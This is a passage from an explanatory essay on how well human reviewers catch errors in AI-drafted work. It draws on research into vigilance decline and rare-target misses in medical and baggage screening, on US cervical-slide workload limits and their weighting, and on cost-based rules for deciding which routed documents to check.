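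Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for the same decline in six earlier experiments with radiologists. The detection rate for abnormal cases fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 over 100 chest CT scans. It did not fall significantly over 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms. Longer sessions may explain the pattern, but the CT scans also scrolled at a fixed speed, so the readers couldn't spend more time on anything doubtful.

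#### A million mammograms

People in experiments know that no patient depends on them, so *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) used records of real screening in England, covering 360 specialists and the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. The specialists found cancers at the same rate even after reading up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They also raised fewer false alarms, with the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests falling from 4.66% to 3.24%.

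In half of the trial, two specialists read each batch of mammograms in opposite orders. Both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so the change can't be explained by the later mammograms being easier. After a break, the recall rate partly rose again, which led to slightly more needless recalls.

These specialists chose when to stop and how long to look, which probably explains much of the difference from radar. A reader who feels their attention slipping can take a break. The result is good evidence against forcing breaks on experts who control their own work, but weak evidence about a reviewer with an hourly quota.

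Norwegian screening data, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also discuss, do show a small loss in detection. Over the first 100 cases in a sitting, correct detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women and false alarms by 10 per 1,000, so readers missed one more cancer for every 50 needless recalls they avoided. This looks more like readers becoming more reluctant to raise an alarm than like exhaustion.

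The decline is much larger in CT scans of the colon, which radiologists check for polyps that may turn into cancer. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 scans at two English hospitals. Of the scans that a radiologist read first in the day, 12.3% led to a confirmed polyp or cancer, compared with 7.6% of those read fifth or later. The decline was similar at both hospitals, although radiologists sped up during the day at only one, so haste can't be the whole cause. Slower radiologists did find somewhat more polyps than faster ones.

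Part of the 40% drop may have occurred because the patients whose scans were read later had fewer polyps. That would also fit the finding that about 90% of the suspected polyps doctors followed up were real, whether the scans were read early or late in the day. This explanation isn't very likely, because both hospitals read scans in date order, but nobody reversed the order to check. Obaro and colleagues recommend taking a break after at most four scans and spending at least 20 minutes on each scan.

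#### Airport baggage

According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, rules for airport baggage screening require a break from continuous viewing every 20 to 30 minutes. Rules for cervical screening require a break every 10 to 15 minutes and also limit how many slides a person may review.

Little field evidence supports the airport limit. At one international airport, some screeners worked their usual 20 minutes while others could work for up to 60 and stop when they liked. Both groups caught a similar share of the simulated threats that the software inserted among the real bags. Detection declined over time when bags came quickly, but there was little sign of a decline at low or medium rates. Only 22 screeners took part, so these results are suggestive at best. If they hold, how long screeners can safely work depends on the pace, and a single time limit will be too strict for a quiet queue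 or too loose for a busy one.

#### The end of a long shift

Tiredness after ten hours differs from a lapse after thirty minutes. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reviews research in which radiologists' errors occurred an average of about nine hours into the shift and peaked between hours 10 and 12. Night work made less difference. The rate of major discrepancies rose from 0.13% by day to 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and from 0.15% to 0.23% for MRI and scans of blood vessels. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts across 1,006 X-rays.

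*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists had more trouble focusing their eyes after a day's work and detected fewer fractures. But the paper adds that, where studied, changes in working hours, pace or interruptions had a negligible effect on errors.

### Errors too rare to expect

A rested, unhurried reviewer can still miss an error because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this with simulated baggage in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*.

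In a similar experiment, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. As Wolfe recounts in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, they missed about 20% of the threats when 20 were spread over 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were spread over 1,000 bags.

Wolfe and others explain the effect with two thresholds: how suspicious something must look before the searcher reports it, and how long the searcher keeps looking before giving up. Each empty bag makes the next threat seem less likely, so the searcher demands stronger evidence and gives up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports both changes. When threats are rare, people look at fewer objects in each bag, answer "nothing there" more quickly, and raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer threats.

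Some misses happen simply because people who have answered "no" many times in a row press the button before they have taken in what they saw. In one experiment, volunteers caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An undo button might similarly help someone who approves drafts all day, though it can't help with an error they never looked at.

Even trained experts miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists during real breast screening, where cancer is rare, and again with a set of cases where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers during real screening and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

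Detection seems to depend on how rare each kind of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a company's AI system makes a mistake in 0.2% of letters, there may be several kinds of mistake, each appearing in well under 0.15% of letters.

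Rare targets aren't missed more often in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes one in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

Where the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false alarms. Organisations can plant known errors in a review queue for a similar purpose. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn. Anyone setting a review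 pace should note that slower answers did not solve the problem. Extra time helps reviewers who use it to look, and those who expect to find nothing may not use it that way.

### Two errors in a thousand

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 letters a day and gets 0.2% of them wrong. The reviewer meets two wrong letters a day on average, and none at all about one day in seven. (One person with six attentive hours would have 22 seconds for each letter, so this reviewer also has a pace problem.)

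We can compare this system with an older one that got 2% wrong. The detection rates below are assumptions. The 80%, 60% and 27% come from the baggage experiments and the game, and are used here to show the possible range.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong letters a day | Caught | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2% | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
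| 0.2% | 27% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The better system lets fewer errors through in every row. In this example, that would be true even if the reviewer caught nothing, because the new system makes only two errors a day and the old one let four through after review. But a manager who measured an 80% detection rate on the old system and assumed it still held would expect 0.4 escaped errors a day from the new one, and might get nearly four times as many. That could matter a great deal if the organisation had relied on review to justify using the system for prescriptions.

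The reviewer also gets less practice. With the old system, they had 16 catches a day to learn from. At a detection rate of 60%, they now make about one a day, and none on 30% of days. Reviewers usually get no feedback on the errors they miss, so they will probably think the system is even better than it is and check even less carefully.

Some of this change in behaviour is sensible. If the reviewer needlessly objects to 1% of correct letters, that is about ten pointless objections a day with either system. With the old system, 16 of 26 objections were right. With the new one, at best two of 12 are. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, gives the point at which an objection is worth making:

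L > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of an escaped error)

Here p is the error rate, and L is how many times as often the suspicious sign appears in wrong letters as in correct ones. Suppose an escaped error is 50 times as bad as a needless objection. At an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is about 1, so the reviewer should act on any sign that points towards an error. At 0.2% it is about 10, so the reviewer should ignore weak signs.

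If an escaped error does 500 times as much harm, the right-hand side returns to about 1. A reviewer of high-consequence items should therefore stay suspicious even when errors are very rare. The experiments suggest that people adjust readily to how often errors occur. It is less clear that they adjust enough to how much harm an error would do, since specialists looking for cancer still missed a larger share of cases when cancer was rare.

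### From images to text

The pace effect carries over most easily to reviewing AI outputs, because patent examiners also review text, and their decisions changed when they had fewer hours. The vigilance decrement is probably weaker for ordinary review of drafts, where the reviewer sets the speed and the text stays available. Supervising live chats is closer to a radar watch. A worker with three conversations open can miss a customer losing patience in one of them, and the AI system may reply before the worker looks back.

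The prevalence effect depends on what people expect, so there is no obvious reason for it to be limited to X-rays, and it also appears when drivers look for road hazards. Its size in text is much harder to guess. Stopping early could do more harm in text, because a specialist can tell a good deal from the first glance at a mammogram, while a reader who stops early in a letter has not seen the last paragraph. But rarity may raise the miss rate less where reviewers already miss most errors, as the primary care physicians did in the simulation even though faulty drafts were common.

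An organisation could measure the effect by copying the method of Evans and colleagues. It would put the same faulty drafts into an ordinary day's queue and into a batch where errors are common, then compare how many its reviewers catch in each.

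## Counting complex items as more work: the example of cervical slide limits

Under a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift, every scan counts as one, whether it takes two minutes to read or twenty. A quota of twenty items an hour has the same flaw, because it doesn't account for how many of them are hard.

Counting units of work instead of items fixes this. If an easy 2-minute item is one unit, a hard 12-minute item is six, and a reviewer can do 30 units in an hour. Twenty easy items come to 20 units, while fifteen easy items and five hard ones come to 45, so a manager can see the overload and give some items to someone else. The right weights are hard to find. US laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have had to use such weights for years, under a federal limit on how much one person may review. Much of their work is now checking places on a slide that a machine has picked out.

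### A legal ceiling

In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A specialist called a cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could turn into cancer. Most slides are normal, so screeners face the same problem as baggage staff, whose targets are also rare.

The slide limit dates from a scandal in November 1987, when the Wall Street Journal reported on cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories at the time paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

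The rule made under that law is 42 CFR 493.1274. Its current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, including slides examined at any other laboratory. The 100 slides must take no less than an eight-hour workday. For people who screen for less time, the ceiling shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

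Four hours allow 50 slides. The 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target.

Each screener also has a personal limit, which can be lower. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets it based on the screener's accuracy, measured by re-examining 10% of the cases the screener called negative and comparing the screener's abnormal findings with the supervisor's own reading. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months. Under this system, a fast screener who misses abnormalities should get a lower limit than a slower, more accurate one.

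Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he estimated that in practice 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of exactly 100 slides. He had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach. The recording forms showed the day's total, but someone had to use a calculator to check it against the hours worked. After a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the screener examined that day.

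*Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) attributes the limit of 100 slides to expert consensus, and the pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Moriarty would first choose the detection rate the laboratory wants, then set the limit at the pace that achieves it. Screening 100 slides in eight hours without a break leaves 4.8 minutes per slide.

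### When machines began choosing what to look at

In 2003 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to check. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, the slide is negative. If anything looks wrong, the screener must examine the whole slide by hand. A second system, FocalPoint GS, which picks out 10 fields, followed in 2008.

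Checking 22 fields takes less time than searching a whole slide, so the FDA approved higher daily limits of 200 slides for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) describes how the manufacturers' trials produced these figures. The researchers recorded how many slides each screener examined per day and the hours spent. They excluded days shorter than four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had dropped. They then multiplied the hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile by eight.

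Hardly any screeners in the trials worked eight-hour days. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, reports that the fastest ThinPrep screener's rate of 230 slides a day was based on days averaging 4.2 hours, in which the screener actually screened about 120 slides. At the one site where screeners averaged 7.8 hours, they screened 109 slides a day. No screener in the published FocalPoint data averaged more than five hours a day. The times also left out checking the patient's history and entering results in the computer.

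The bigger flaw was that the limits counted every slide once, whether or not it needed a full review. A flat limit of this kind can be right only for the mix of items on which it was measured. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full review. In a laboratory where half of them do, 200 slides would require 100 full reviews, the legal maximum for a day, plus field checks on the other 100 slides.

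The counting had caused confusion since the machines came out. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that enforces the rule, found laboratories counting slides in different ways and asked the FDA in August 2009 to clarify. Inspectors from the College of American Pathologists had been accepting up to 200 slides. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, adds that both devices had trouble with unsatisfactory slides and certain types of abnormal cell, so the screeners' attention mattered more than the high limits implied. The FDA also found that supervisors were not setting personal limits for screeners as the law required.

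### How the FDA set the weights

In July 2010 the FDA told laboratories to weight each slide by the kind of review it received and keep the weighted total within 100.

| Kind of review | Minutes implied by the trials | Weight implied by the trials | FDA weight | Minutes at the FDA weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-selected fields only | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Full manual review | 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
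| Fields, then full manual review | 6.15 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 7.2 |

Faison's derivation starts from the legal 4.8 minutes for a full review. On a ThinPrep day of 200 slides, 22% of them, or 44, get full reviews. These take 211 of the 480 minutes, leaving 269 minutes for the field checks on all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes each. The FocalPoint limit, with 170 slides and 31% full reviews, gives almost the same answer. Faison takes this as support for the method, but it is only modest support because both limits came from the same kind of extrapolation and both calculations use the 4.8 minutes, which comes from a ceiling that nobody had measured.

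Faison judged weights such as 0.28 too awkward for daily laboratory use, so the FDA chose the rounder 0.5 and 1.5. Both are higher than the trials implied, which makes the count safer as well as simpler. A screener now reaches the ceiling at about 139 slides instead of 200 if 22% need full review, and at 100 slides if 50% do.

In one FDA example, a screener examines 15 conventional smears and 20 other slides by hand, checks only the fields on 60 more, and does both kinds of review on another 20. The weighted count is 95, which is within the limit even though the screener reviewed 115 slides. In another example, someone works four hours at each of two laboratories, and the two counts are added for a total of 87.5. A person who checks AI outputs for two contractors on the same day would also need a combined count.

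Not everyone accepted the weight of 1.5. Bredt told Paxton there was some merit in the argument that a slide that gets a full review should count as one, because a screener who has already seen the suspicious fields has a head start. The weight also leaves a screener who wants to get through more slides with less room under a ceiling each time they find something suspicious, but rewards them for it if the ceiling is treated as a target. This is probably why the ban on using the ceiling as a target also needs a rule about how often screeners do the full review.

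### Was 100 too many?

A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, concluded in 2011 that the ceiling was too high for machine-assisted screening. It recommended an average of no more than 70 weighted slides a day and no more than seven hours of screening, with real breaks. In an example from Elsheikh (2015), a screener examines 100 slides, and 20 of them need a full review. Those 20 count as 1.5 slides each and the other 80 count as 0.5 each, for a weighted total of 30 + 40 = 70.

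The counting method also affects how to read the evidence. Nearly all the studies counted each slide as one, so their "100 slides a day" is roughly equivalent to the task force's 70. At the same share of full reviews, the FDA's ceiling of 100 allows about 143 actual slides.

Renshaw and Elsheikh compared studies of the ThinPrep machine with studies of manual screening. Below 60 actual slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the machine helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. Above 103, that advantage disappeared.

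Two small experiments then deliberately raised the pace. In each, three screeners, who were given no quota, worked first at their usual speed, then as fast as they could without lowering quality, and then 15% faster still.

With ThinPrep, the screeners went from an average of 87 slides a day to 118, and the share they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The drop was mainly in slides with uncertain changes. Among the slides they still reported as uncertain, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. This suggests that the screeners had begun to want stronger evidence before reporting a slide as uncertain. With FocalPoint, the pace rose from 77 slides a day to 114, and the share called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The share of slides that got a full review halved, from 38% to 19%.

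Six screeners over six to eight weeks is a small study, and the fast phase always came last, so pace wasn't the only thing that changed. The screeners might also have adapted with more practice or feedback. Elsheikh accepts these limits but points out that both laboratories got the same result with different machines, and that few laboratories can spare three screeners for months to run a better experiment. The findings also fit those on patent examiners, who cut back on the most laborious kind of rejection when they had fewer hours.

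Elsheikh's timings make the result plausible. Handling a slide takes about 48 seconds and the computer work another 43, however fast the screener is. At 200 slides in eight hours, that leaves 53 seconds to view 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides, it leaves 8.9 seconds each. Doubling the pace therefore cuts viewing time by almost three-quarters. Most of the missed abnormalities in the studies were visible in at least one of the fields the machine had selected, so the screener had been shown them but failed to recognise them.

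The task force added a second rule that at least 15% of slides should get a full review, or twice the share of slides with abnormal cells if that is higher. Without this rule, a laboratory could stay within the limit of 70 by doing hardly any full reviews, and could then give each screener up to 140 slides a day. Elsheikh mentions a laboratory where the share of slides getting a full review had fallen to 3%.

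Some laboratory staff wanted the opposite change. In a public comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) objected that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening and much of today's data entry, and asked for flexibility as technology changes. Paxton also heard that some laboratory directors think certain screeners do better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm. That may be true of a few people, and a personal limit could allow for it if the federal ceiling did not prevent that. But it is a weak case for raising the ceiling for everyone, since the evidence on pace suggests that screeners generally do worse at higher speeds.

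Gutierrez, of the FDA, proposed giving each screener their own weights. A government study had timed 102 screeners, and the median full review was close to the assumed 4.8 minutes. Using the 75th percentile time instead could have required changing the ceiling of 100. Under the proposal, the machine would start everyone at the median, then update each screener's weights, within fixed bounds, based on their performance over the previous two to four weeks. If "performance" means speed, a screener who rushes would get lighter weights and be allowed to screen more, though the bounds would limit how much more.

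### Other limits, and a change in New York

Some places limit the work differently. California caps screening at 80 slides a day. NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Laboratory Organisation* (2003) sets daily time periods for screeners in British laboratories and calls for a 20-minute break, ideally away from the screening room. Moriarty told Paxton that European laboratories are often not under the same pressure for volume as American ones.

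The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) also allow a screener 80 Pap slides a day, or 100 slides in total if no more than 80 are Pap slides. A laboratory director can raise a screener's limit to 96 based on evidence of experience and accuracy. Screeners who start using a machine-assisted system have their limits reassessed every three months instead of every six during the first year. More frequent reassessment is a sensible precaution for any team that gets a new AI tool.

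In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit from 80 weighted slides to 100. The draft revision of the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) also deletes the exception for individual screeners. It still prorates the limit by hours spent examining slides, so the limit for a screener with six and a half hours at the microscope would rise from 65 weighted slides to 81. The state could propose this because the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the public health law* (2024) removed the figure of 80 from the statute. The current law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires only that state rules be at least as strict as federal ones. The department invited comments on the proposal until 4 September, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* page. The new limit would match the federal ceiling, though the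 evidence on machine-assisted screening favours a lower one.

### A faster system raises the question again

Newer systems photograph the whole slide and use AI to select a gallery of the most relevant cells for the screener. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these systems with ThinPrep at a large commercial laboratory. Two screener-pathologist pairs each reviewed 750 cases on both systems, two weeks apart. Two of the researchers work for Hologic, which makes both products.

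Average review time fell from 138.0 seconds a case to 70.1 with the new system. The reviewers' agreement with the original diagnosis rose from 75.9% to 85.1% in abnormal cases, though with only 87 such cases the difference could be chance. In normal cases, agreement fell from 96.1% to 92.0%. The screeners also sent 247 cases to a pathologist, up from 153, so some of the work moved to scarcer staff, although total time still fell by about half.

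Murphy and colleagues conclude that the system saves time without compromising accuracy. It clearly saves time, but its accuracy is less certain. The original diagnoses came from the laboratory's routine ThinPrep work, so they may favour the older system. Only four cases had definite high-grade lesions, the ones that matter most, which is too few to show whether faster review misses them.

A regulator could repeat the mistake of 2003. Screeners alone averaged 65 seconds a case, which comes to more than 440 cases in eight hours, but nobody in the study worked such a day. Laboratories will want high limits because they face staff shortages, growing volumes and short deadlines at the same time, as *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes. Screening times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 seconds. When times are this uneven, a few slow cases usually pull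 the mean above the median, so a limit based on median times would underestimate a day's work.

### Weights for text

Under the FDA's count, every machine-assisted slide starts at 0.5, and the screener adds 1 after seeing something that calls for a full review, so nobody has to predict which slides will be hard. A team that checks AI-drafted replies could likewise weight each reply by what the reviewer did.

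| What the reviewer did | Assumed time | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared the draft with the customer's message | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Also looked up the account or the policy | 6 minutes | 3 |
| Also rewrote the draft, or rejected it with reasons | 12 minutes | 6 |

A reviewer with six attentive hours a day has 180 units, which could cover 90 simple checks, 20 checks with a look-up and 5 rewrites, or 115 items in total. On another day, the same 180 units might cover 60 simple checks, 20 look-ups and 10 rewrites, which is only 90 items but just as much work.

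As with full reviews, a reviewer under pressure can keep the count down by not opening the account, so the team would need to track the share of items that get a look-up and investigate when it falls.

A count made afterwards is no help to a manager planning tomorrow's shifts, who needs an estimate before anyone opens the item. Naito proposes one for patent applications, court filings and scientific papers, built only from things a computer can count, such as claims, pages and citations. For each feature, the count in the new document is divided by the median count in a fixed set of older ones, to give a ratio x. The score is then

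S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each w is a weight that says how strongly that feature affects review time. The "max" means that a feature at or below the median counts as 1, so an ordinary document scores 1 overall.

The large patent application has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty citations. If the medians are 15, 30 and 20, the ratios are 3.3, 4 and 4. The score is then about 53 if every weight is 1, but about 7 if every weight is 0.5. The application could therefore need seven times the ordinary review time or fifty, depending on the weights, and only records of real reviews can show which weights are right.

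Naito multiplies the features because they interact. An examiner compares each claim with each earlier source, so doubling the number of both roughly quadruples the comparisons. The floor at 1 stops a low count from offsetting a high one. Without it, a document with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and citations would score 0.4, less than an ordinary application. For many texts, addition may work better, since reading three separate paragraphs takes about three times as long as reading one. Naito suggests testing both versions against recorded review times and keeping whichever predicts new cases better.

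Some evidence supports the individual components of a combined score. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications, in which those with more claims took longer to examine. But nobody has yet checked a combined score of this kind against review time in any of the fields Naito discusses.

Counting features also gives people a reason to change them. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. Naito hopes that combining several features will make this harder, but expects AI to get better at it. A company reviewing its own AI's drafts has a milder version of the problem. If management wants more items per shift, someone can tell the system to write shorter drafts, and the score will fall even if each sentence takes longer to check. Naito's fixed reference set helps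 in the opposite case, when AI makes all documents longer, because a median that moved with them would make the longer documents look ordinary.

### Short drafts that take a long time

Length mainly indicates reading time, which may be a small part of the work. Naito's three components of review (classifying a statement, judging it and responding to the verdict) can all take a lot of work even when the message is short. To review "Your refund of £240 will arrive by Friday", the reviewer has to check the amount against the account and the promised date against what the payments team can do. If the date is wrong, the reviewer also has to find out the real one and perhaps warn the customer about a missed bill.

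The time each component takes also changes differently as AI improves. Naito expects judging to get quicker, but largely because reviewers who rarely find errors check less. Responding takes as long as before, and so does classifying, because a general-purpose system can still produce any kind of statement. A manager who cuts every weight after a model upgrade would therefore undercount classifying and responding, and would reward reviewers for judging less carefully.

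Almost any score based only on the draft would fail for the one about a stomach virus, written for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, because a program that counts words can't detect what the draft leaves out. It is more promising to measure the material the reviewer has to consult, such as the length of the patient's message, the number of symptoms or medicines in it, and the number of records the reviewer has to open. Even these measures would not show that one symptom in a short message changes what the reply should say.

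Another weakness of fitting the weights to recorded review times is that they show how long reviewers spent, not how long they needed. The online workers who checked emissions figures took no longer over wrong figures than over correct ones, so weights fitted to their times would make the hardest errors look as quick to check as the rest. It would be better to time reviewers without quotas as they check a sample of drafts with known errors, and to use only the times of those who found the error.

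Until a team has such data, it can follow the FDA and round the weights up. It can also limit each reviewer's hours and units, as Naito recommends for whole institutions. If the weights then turn out too low, some items will be left unreviewed at the end of the day, but nobody will have had to rush to meet the count.

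## Deciding which items get review and how much

Review teams often can't check everything. The usual rule is to check an item when the harm that review will probably prevent outweighs the reviewer's time.

Bartolucci and Vivo turn this rule into a formula. A reviewer glances at a draft, notices any warning signs (a vague citation, a missing calculation, an unusual request) and judges that it has a probability π of being wrong. If the reviewer then spends r hours on it, the expected cost is

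θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of the review. θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, including the delay to everything else in the queue, so it rises when the backlog grows. The second term is the expected harm from an error the review misses. K is the harm one missed error does, in the same units as θ, and κ is the reviewer's verification skill, as before. For simplicity, this version assumes that a long enough review would catch every error.

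More review is worthwhile as long as the second term falls faster than the first one rises. At the very start, expected harm falls by κKπ per hour of review, while the cost rises by θ per hour. Review is therefore worth starting only if κKπ is greater than θ, which means that π has to exceed

π* = θ/(κK)

Above that threshold, the reviewer should continue until the two rates are equal. Solving for r gives

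r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses κ = 2 per hour and K = 10, so at θ = 1 an escaped error does as much harm as losing ten hours of reviewer time.

| Error risk π | Review time at θ = 1 | Review time at θ = 2 | Review time at θ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 21 minutes | None | None |
| 20% | 42 minutes | 21 minutes | None |
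| 50% | 69 minutes | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |

Every reviewed item ends up with the same remaining risk, which equals the threshold. At θ = 1, a draft that starts with a 50% risk and one that starts with a 10% risk both leave review at 5%. At θ = 4, reviewed items leave with a 20% risk, so a team that is short of time passes on more risk even in the items it does check.

If half of the errors are undetectable however long the reviewer looks, the threshold doubles, from 5% to 10% at θ = 1, because the same review time catches fewer errors.

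Like the detection curve, the formula leaves out the time spent reading the case. If reading takes six minutes, the threshold at θ = 1 rises from 5% to about 9%, and any item above it deserves at least 17 minutes of checking, in addition to the reading time.

### Sorting letters, emails and claims

Document routing suits this rule because the checks are short and take about the same time. Software usually starts by converting the document to text and assigning it to a category. eFileTexas (2024), the electronic filing service for Texas courts, describes five steps for a court filing. One program watches the queue and locks each new filing, and a second downloads the document and classifies it. A third compares what the filer typed into the form with the document. A fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and a fifth enters it in the court's records.

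The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, handles letters in a similar way. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, its software reads about 25,000 letters and other documents a day that arrive without a standard form. The software removes personal details and gives most documents one of nine labels, such as "change of address", which staff use to send them to the right team.

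Email systems often add a confidence score, which estimates how likely their label is to be correct. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal et al., 2018) describes a helpdesk system that sends a request straight to a support team if the score is above a set threshold, and otherwise puts it in a queue for a person to sort. The software routed more than 90% of requests itself.

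Suppose an office receives 10,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are appeals with deadlines. A person can check an item's destination in 30 seconds and catches 90% of errors.

| | Routine items | Appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items a day | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share misrouted | 1% | 3% |
| Harm from one misrouted item | 5 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Average harm one check prevents | 2.7 seconds | 16.2 minutes |
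| Time to check them all | 75 hours | 8.3 hours |

Checking an appeal takes 30 seconds and saves 0.03 × 0.9 × 600 minutes, or 16.2 minutes. Checking a routine item would also take 30 seconds but save only 2.7 seconds. Checking only the appeals takes about 8 hours a day, compared with about 83 hours for checking everything.

The answer for routine items doesn't depend much on the assumption that a misrouted item takes 5 minutes to deal with. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* reports that when a letter came back undelivered, staff took about 5 minutes to open it and search for the address, and about 20 more to stop further letters and correct the record. If a misrouted routine item took 25 minutes to deal with, a check would save 13.5 seconds on average, still less time than the check takes.

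### When the label itself is wrong

This calculation assumes that the office knows which items are appeals. In practice, it has only the label the system assigned, and misrouting an appeal often means labelling it as something else. If all 30 of the day's misrouted appeals carry a routine label, checking the items labelled as appeals won't find any of them. The office will believe it has covered its riskiest work, but those appeals will still cause 300 hours of harm a day.

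Those 30 appeals also make the routine pile worth checking. An average check there now prevents about 110 seconds of harm and takes 30 seconds, so the office should check everything after all. Eight hidden appeals would be enough to justify this. A 90% detection rate is optimistic when only one item in 300 is a hidden appeal, because people often miss rare targets, but with all 30 hidden, checking would still be worthwhile at a 30% detection rate.

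A cheaper remedy is to search every document for signs of the dangerous category before relying on its label. DWP does something like this with software that first checks each letter for signs that the writer may be at risk, for example from suicide or domestic abuse, and reports letters with such signs to staff. Only the remaining letters receive one of the nine labels. A letter about a new bank account that also mentions suicide should therefore reach someone quickly.

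DWP publishes no error rate, so it is unclear how often this works. Developers tested the model on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, and made sure it passed. A model that gets 15 out of 15 right could still have an error rate as high as 18%. The real rate may be much lower, and staff reviewed the output daily after launch to adjust the thresholds.

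DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* gives figures for another system, which flags urgent messages from people who receive Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The model scores about 2 million messages a month and flags those above a threshold. In 2024, 15.3% of flagged messages were urgent, and the model flagged 79.7% of the urgent ones. More than five in six flags were false alarms, which is reasonable if each takes a minute to check and a missed message could lead to a death.

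Case managers still read the messages that the model doesn't flag, so a wrong label delays a reply but doesn't prevent one. But the 79.7% may be too high. In the data used to build the model, staff had flagged only messages that contained certain key words, so urgent messages without those words may have counted as not urgent.

Wrong labels do more damage when they end the process. The US Department of Veterans Affairs received over nine million packets of mail in 2025, and automation and contractors handled nearly all of them. About 69,000 went to the department's own staff, who certified 20,750 as unidentifiable, meaning they couldn't match the packet to a claimant.

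VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Unidentifiable Mail Certification Process* (2026) estimated that about 21% of the packets certified as unidentifiable between July 2018 and March 2025 contained enough information to identify the sender. One veteran's disability claim waited nearly seven years.

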